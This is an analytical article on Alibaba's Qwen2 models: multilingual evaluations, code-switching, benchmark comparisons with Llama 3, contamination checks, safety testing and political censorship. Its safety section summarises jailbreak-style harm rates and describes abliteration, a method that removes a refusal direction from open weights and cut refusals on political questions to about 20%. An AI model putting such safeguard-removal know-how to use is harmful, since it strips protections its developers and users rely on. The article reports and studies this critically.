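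The large gains in mathematics may come more from better mathematical ability than from better command of the languages, since Qwen2-72B also gained ten points over Qwen1.5-72B on GSM8K, which is in English. Translation depends more directly on language skill, and scores there rose by only about two points. In the exams, Qwen1.5-110B had already come within a point of Qwen2-72B, so the new data mainly helped a smaller model reach that level.

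After post-training, Qwen2-72B-Instruct came close to the leading commercial models of the time. It scored 78.0 on a translated version of the general knowledge test MMLU and 86.6 on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test. Qwen reported scores of 79.3 and 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had scored 68.4 and 71.7.

### Human evaluation in ten languages

Automatic tests mostly check whether an answer is correct, but a correct answer can still be awkwardly written. For each of ten languages, the team therefore hired one professional annotator with a degree in that language to grade answers from 1 to 5.

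| Language | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.86 | 3.44 | 4.15 |
| French | 4.01 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| Indonesian | 3.83 | 4.09 | 4.40 |
| Japanese | 3.63 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| Korean | 4.14 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
| Portuguese | 3.97 | 3.86 | 4.09 |
| Russian | 4.15 | 4.27 | 4.25 |
| Spanish | 4.10 | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Thai | 3.75 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.91 | 3.84 | 3.98 |
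| **Average** | **3.93** | **3.98** | **4.15** |

Qwen2 beat GPT-4-Turbo in Arabic, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese, but did not beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in any language. Qwen2's average was close to GPT-4-Turbo's largely because GPT-4-Turbo did badly in Arabic. Without Arabic, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.10.

A single annotator can rank several models by one consistent standard, but with only one per language there is no way to measure how much a second would disagree. Scores are also not comparable across languages. Qwen2 may have scored lower in Japanese (3.63) than in Russian (4.15) only because the Japanese annotator was stricter. The team did not publish the number of test cases or state whether the annotators knew which model had written an answer. Qwen2's lead of 0.02 in Spanish is therefore not evidence that it performed better in that language.

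The ten annotators together provide better evidence. All ten favoured Claude over Qwen2, and the chance of that would be about one in a thousand if the two models were equally good. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Qwen2, six languages to four, could easily be chance.

Qwen also broke the scores down by task. Qwen2 and GPT-4-Turbo scored nearly the same in knowledge, creative writing and mathematics. GPT-4-Turbo was clearly better only at understanding, where it scored 4.29 to Qwen2's 4.07.

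### Code-switching and Lin's promise

Language models sometimes switch languages when they shouldn't, an error researchers also call language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this error from the deliberate switching common among bilingual people. Qwen users were familiar with the problem before Qwen2.

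In an April 2024 Hacker News thread about Qwen1.5-110B, one commenter complained that Qwen models tended to switch to Chinese for a few words at random. Lin, replying as justinlin610, called code-switching "a serious problem of ours" because it affected English-speaking users. He said it was hard to eliminate in a multilingual model, but that the team would try to fix it in Qwen2. Another commenter had seen the problem in smaller and older Qwen models but not in the 110B demo.

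A third commenter considered the language switching trivial to fix. A model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the software can rule out all tokens with Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. This works for someone who never wants those characters, but it also prevents the model from translating into Chinese or quoting a Chinese name in the original characters. It also doesn't stop the model from switching from English to French.

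In June, the Qwen team announced that it had put significant effort into reducing code-switching, and that tests with prompts that often trigger it had confirmed "a substantial reduction" in Qwen2. The team gave no figures and did not explain what it had changed, and the July report does not mention the problem. The team did try to fix the problem, as Lin had promised, but how far it succeeded is unknown.

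A figure for code-switching would have been easy to give. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) defines a code-switching ratio as the share of responses that contain any text in the unwanted language, even a single word, when the prompt calls for none. *SASFT* (2025) used this kind of measure to track switches into Chinese by five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Models in all three families switched, more often in Thai and Arabic than in the other languages tested. The problem was therefore not unique to Qwen, which supports Lin's remark that multilingual models have trouble getting rid of it.

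Lin later co-wrote a paper on a remedy with three others. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that switches into the wrong language are infrequent and that a token in the right language is usually among the model's top candidates. Part of the cause is that the table a model uses to score those candidates tends to have larger numbers for languages with plenty of training text, which gives their tokens an unfair advantage.

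Their solution is a small add-on network that predicts which groups of languages are appropriate at each point and blocks tokens from other groups only when needed. Unlike a blanket ban on Chinese characters, it allows legitimate switches between languages, and the model needs no retraining. It often cut language confusion to about a tenth without making the models worse at their tasks. Qwen3 was among the models tested, so the Qwen team was still working on the problem 16 months after the release of Qwen2.

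## The gap with Llama and the safety tests

In 2024, developers of open-weight models compared their models with Meta's Llama. Whether Qwen closed the gap depends on the measure. Qwen2 passed Llama 3 on base-model test scores in June 2024, but people ranked its chat model's answers below Llama 3's. Qwen did not overtake Llama in downloads, a sign of how many developers use the weights, until later.

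### Qwen1.5 against Llama 2 and Llama 3

When Qwen1.5 came out in February 2024, Qwen reported that the 72B base model beat Llama-2-70B on all eight tests in its comparison. The scores included 77.5 to 69.8 on MMLU (general knowledge), 41.5 to 23.7 on HumanEval (programming) and 34.1 to 10.6 on MATH (competition mathematics). But Llama 2 was already seven months old, having come out in July 2023, and its successor, Llama 3, followed in April 2024 (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

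Qwen1.5-110B came out the same month as Llama 3. Qwen called the base model "at least competitive" with Llama-3-70B. The Qwen model scored higher on seven of ten tests, but it had over 50% more parameters. The team had barely changed its training methods since the 72B model, so it credited the improvement over that model to size. Llama 3 had shown how much a model could gain from more training data, and the team planned to scale up both data and model size for Qwen2. It more than doubled the data, but the largest open-weight Qwen2 model had only 72 billion parameters.

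Lin was more cautious about the chat version. In the Hacker News thread on the 110B model, one commenter thought Llama 3's HumanEval score of 45.7 must be wrong because the instruct version scored 81.7. Lin explained that the table covered base models, and that Qwen claimed only that its base model "might be comparable". He wrote that the instruct model had "much room to improve especially on human eval", which could mean either the HumanEval programming test or evaluation by people.

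The July technical report supports him on the programming test. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 74.4 on HumanEval, seven points below Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The gap was much wider on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that software can verify, such as a length limit. The Qwen model scored 57.5 and the Llama model 77.3.

### Qwen2-72B against Llama-3-70B

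Yang and colleagues compared both the base and the instruct versions of the two models:

| | Llama-3-70B base | Qwen2-72B base | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.5 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 55.6 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| HumanEval | 48.2 | 64.6 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 70.4 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 80.2 |
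| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.0 | 89.5 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 69.0 |

The Qwen2 base model scored higher than Llama on 13 of the 15 tests of English, code and mathematics in the full table. Llama led by less than half a point on the other two, the common-sense tests HellaSwag and Winogrande. The smaller models showed the same pattern, with Qwen2-7B beating Llama-3-8B by 70.3 to 66.6 on MMLU and by 44.2 to 20.5 on MATH.

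Small leads in such tables mean little. In April, Qwen reported scores of 76.6 on BBH, a reasoning test, and 55.1 on MBPP for the same Llama-3-70B base model. In July, it reported 81.0 and 70.4. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from how the team ran or scored the tests. Qwen2's 1.4-point lead on BBH could easily disappear under another setup. Its 16-point lead on HumanEval is much harder to attribute to the setup, but the instruction data in Qwen2's pre-training may have helped, since the base models had to solve those problems without worked examples.

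After post-training, Qwen2's lead over Llama shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3 on MMLU and from 6.5 to 0.2 on GSM8K, but more than doubled on MATH, to 18.6. Most people use the instruct models, where Qwen2's clear advantage was in harder mathematics and on MMLU-Pro.

### How people rated the chat models

When Lin announced Qwen2 on the podcast ThursdAI in June, the host said in summary that Qwen had beaten Llama-3-70B and become the top open-source model. Jiang's article *Alibaba says new AI model Qwen2 bests Meta’s Llama 3* reported the company's benchmark claims in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.

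Qwen2 did less well with human judges. On the LMSYS leaderboard, also called Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 9 June, Willison (2024) noted in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* that Qwen2 ranked 15th, level with Command R+, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the highest-rated open model at 11th. Qwen2 had been released only days earlier, and a gap of four places can reflect a small difference in votes.

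The ranking still matters because the team had used automatic tests as substitutes for human preference. Qwen2-72B-Instruct beat Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 48.1 to 41.1 on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge. It also led by 86.7 to 84.0 on MixEval, whose results Yang and colleagues describe as close to those of Chatbot Arena. Human voters, however, ranked the Llama model higher.

The team's own English tests also favoured Llama:

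| | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 83.06 | 83.00 |
| Comprehension | 76.31 | 73.58 |
| Coding | 57.18 | 53.03 |
| Mathematics | 79.70 | 82.15 |
| **Average** | **74.06** | **72.94** |

This result is easier to trust because the team had little reason to publish one that hurt its own model. Yang and colleagues blamed the amount of English in pre-training and the quantity and diversity of the post-training data, but they did not test either explanation.

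The weakness was much clearer in the 7B model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 54.7 on IFEval, compared with 72.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their model "greatly falls behind" and planned to improve the post-training data. The 72B model did not have this problem, scoring 77.6 to its Llama counterpart's 77.3.

Leonard Lin, an outside tester who trains Japanese-language models and is a different person from Lin Junyang, also preferred Llama. He found that Qwen2-72B did "a fair bit worse" than Llama-3-70B-Instruct for his own purposes, but gave no scores. He reported this in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, which Willison recommends in a post of the same name.

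### Did the training data contain the test questions?

To reduce contamination, the Qwen team searched its training data for runs of tokens that also appeared in the tests. Common phrases, formulas and lines of code produce many accidental matches, so the team added a further condition. It removed a training text *s*ₜ only if some test text *s*ₑ satisfied

$$|\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \ge 13 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \ge 0.6 \times \min(|s_t|, |s_e|)$$

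LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other tokens in between. The vertical bars stand for length. A training text therefore had to share at least 13 tokens with a test text, and the shared part had to be at least 60% as long as the shorter text.

Afterwards the team ran a stricter check for remaining overlap. They flagged every test question that shared 13 consecutive tokens with the training data, without the 60% condition, and recalculated the scores on the other questions.

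| | Questions flagged | Qwen2-72B-Instruct, all → unflagged | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, all → unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 75.0% | 86.0 → 87.0 | 79.9 → 87.8 |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 37.7% | 69.2 → 69.2 | 59.1 → 58.9 |
| MATH | 31.7% | 69.0 → 74.6 | 52.9 → 57.6 |
| MBPP | 29.6% | 80.2 → 79.7 | 67.2 → 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.6% | 64.4 → 65.6 | 44.1 → 46.5 |
| MMLU | 11.2% | 82.3 → 83.2 | 70.5 → 71.3 |
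| GPQA | 1.0% | 42.4 → 41.8 | 34.3 → 34.1 |
| IFEval | 0.9% | 77.6 → 77.4 | 54.7 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 93.2 → 92.8 | 85.7 → 85.6 |

If the models had memorised the flagged questions, their scores should have fallen when those questions were removed. Most scores held steady or rose, and none fell by more than a point. Yang and colleagues concluded that most of the flagged questions were false alarms and that contamination had no significant effect.

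The evidence is weaker than it looks because only about 41 of HumanEval's 164 problems remained. Each is worth 2.4 points, so chance alone could easily move a score by five points in either direction.

MATH has thousands of questions, so chance is less of a concern, but the unflagged questions seem to be easier. The 72B model scored 69.0 overall and 74.6 on the unflagged questions, so it must have scored about 57 on the flagged ones. Longer questions have more chances to match something in the training data and may also be harder. A model could therefore have gained from seeing the flagged questions and still have done worse on them. Scoring Llama-3-70B on the same two groups would have helped to separate difficulty from memorisation, but the report doesn't include that comparison.

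A search for 13 identical tokens also misses reworded or translated questions. This matters for Qwen2 because language models wrote some of its training data.

Other programming results were mixed. Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 79.9 to 62.2 on HumanEval but lost by 36.4 to 42.6 on the Qwen team's own English coding test. Its training may have suited the well-known public tests, or the private test may just cover other skills. The Qwen model also led by 26.6 to 17.3 on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding recent contest problems to limit contamination, so at least part of its programming advantage was probably real.

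### The safety test

The team tested Qwen2-72B-Instruct with prompts that tend to get past a model's safeguards, in several languages. Yang and colleagues report the share of responses that were harmful:

| | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |

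Qwen2 did much better than Mixtral, the other open-weight model. The team also concluded that Qwen2 did better than GPT-4, but the two models' rates differ by at most one percentage point, and the report does not give the number of prompts. If the two models' errors were independent, it would take roughly 2,400 prompts per model to distinguish the difference in fraud rates from chance, and more than 25,000 for the difference in pornography rates.

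The report also leaves out the list of languages, the version of GPT-4 and how answers were judged harmful. The comparison does not include Llama 3, so it cannot show whether Qwen2 was safer than its main open-weight rival. The team also did not report how often Qwen2 refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would have scored zero, the best possible result, in every row.

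The team saw "much room" for improvement, especially with pornography, which it said even people find hard to identify. Lin Junyang's remarks on Hacker News and ThursdAI dealt with quality, model sizes, context length and language switching, and don't show what he thought of the models' safety.

Training a model to refuse offers limited protection once its weights are public. Leonard Lin demonstrated this on Qwen2-7B-Instruct with abliteration, a method that finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it. On his set of politically sensitive questions, the refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. The model's overall score on MixEval barely changed, from 0.4345 to 0.4285.

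Developers can also avoid the refusal training by starting from the base model. The group Cognitive Computations did this for its Dolphin versions of Qwen2. According to ThursdAI's host, the Qwen team had contacted Dolphin's developers in advance, and one version came out with Qwen2.

### Political censorship

The team's four safety categories do not include politics. Leonard Lin tested Qwen2 on political questions over a weekend in June 2024 because he was considering it as a starting point for his own models. He asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest topics that China censors, tried the resulting questions on Qwen2-7B-Instruct in English, and kept about 95 that it reliably refused to answer. They covered subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Uyghurs and ways around China's internet controls. When Claude translated the questions into Chinese, the model refused over 80% fewer of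 them than in English.

That figure applies only to these questions. Leonard Lin selected them because the model refused them in English, so the English refusal rate was close to 100% by design. This method excluded any question that the model refused only in Chinese. A fair comparison would need questions selected without looking at the answers in either language.

Fewer refusals also did not mean more open answers. When asked about the detention camps in Xinjiang, the model refused in English, but its Chinese answer was that reports of them were a complete lie. Abliteration removed the English refusal and exposed much the same denial, which was the Chinese government's position.

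The wording of a question also affected the model's answers. When Leonard Lin asked about the political status of Taiwan, the model answered that Taiwan had never been a country. When he asked it to describe Taiwan, it said the island had been self-governed since 1949. In three attempts at one question about the Uyghurs, the model gave two different defences of government policy and refused to answer once.

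In another case, he asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found in a hut in rural China in 2022. The model's English response was a refusal, and its Chinese response was an unrelated story set in the 1930s. Claude, which he used as a translator, called this a clear example of censorship. The story could also be an ordinary error, since small models often generate false answers about events that their training data barely covers.

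Leonard Lin found few signs of these problems in the Dolphin models. This suggests that much of the censorship came from post-training, though he advised developers to check for bias from pre-training too.

### The gap since 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the same month as the Qwen2 technical report. Its largest model had 405 billion parameters, so the Llama model that Qwen2-72B had been compared with was no longer Meta's best. Qwen2.5 followed in September, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as competitive with the 405B Llama model. At two bytes per parameter, the Qwen weights take about 145 GB and the Llama weights about 810 GB, so even roughly equal performance would have been a large practical advantage for Qwen.

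Developers' use of the models shifted more slowly. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads by August 2025, more than a year after Qwen2. By 2026 Qwen was far ahead of Llama. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures of about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen that year, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Fortune (2026) gives the same figures for Google and Meta but 3 billion for Qwen, which CCPIT explains is a cumulative total across all platforms.

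Downloads measure use imperfectly, since one automated system can fetch the same files many times. The number of models other people have built on Qwen is better evidence. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448, 4.7 times the number for Llama.

Lin did not expect popularity to turn into technical leadership soon. In January 2026, two months before he left Alibaba, he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). When asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years, he answered "Below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic (Liu, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*). Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the same estimate but describes the question as whether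 a Chinese company could leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs.

Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu blamed a shortage of resources and US chip export controls. It also mentions an analyst's suspicion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy more powerful chips, which would have given them a reason to sound pessimistic.

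By late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was ahead of the best American one but behind the leading closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

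Alibaba no longer had the strongest Chinese model. In September 2026, ifeng's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* reported that Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8 Max, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's agent index but seventh on its general intelligence index.
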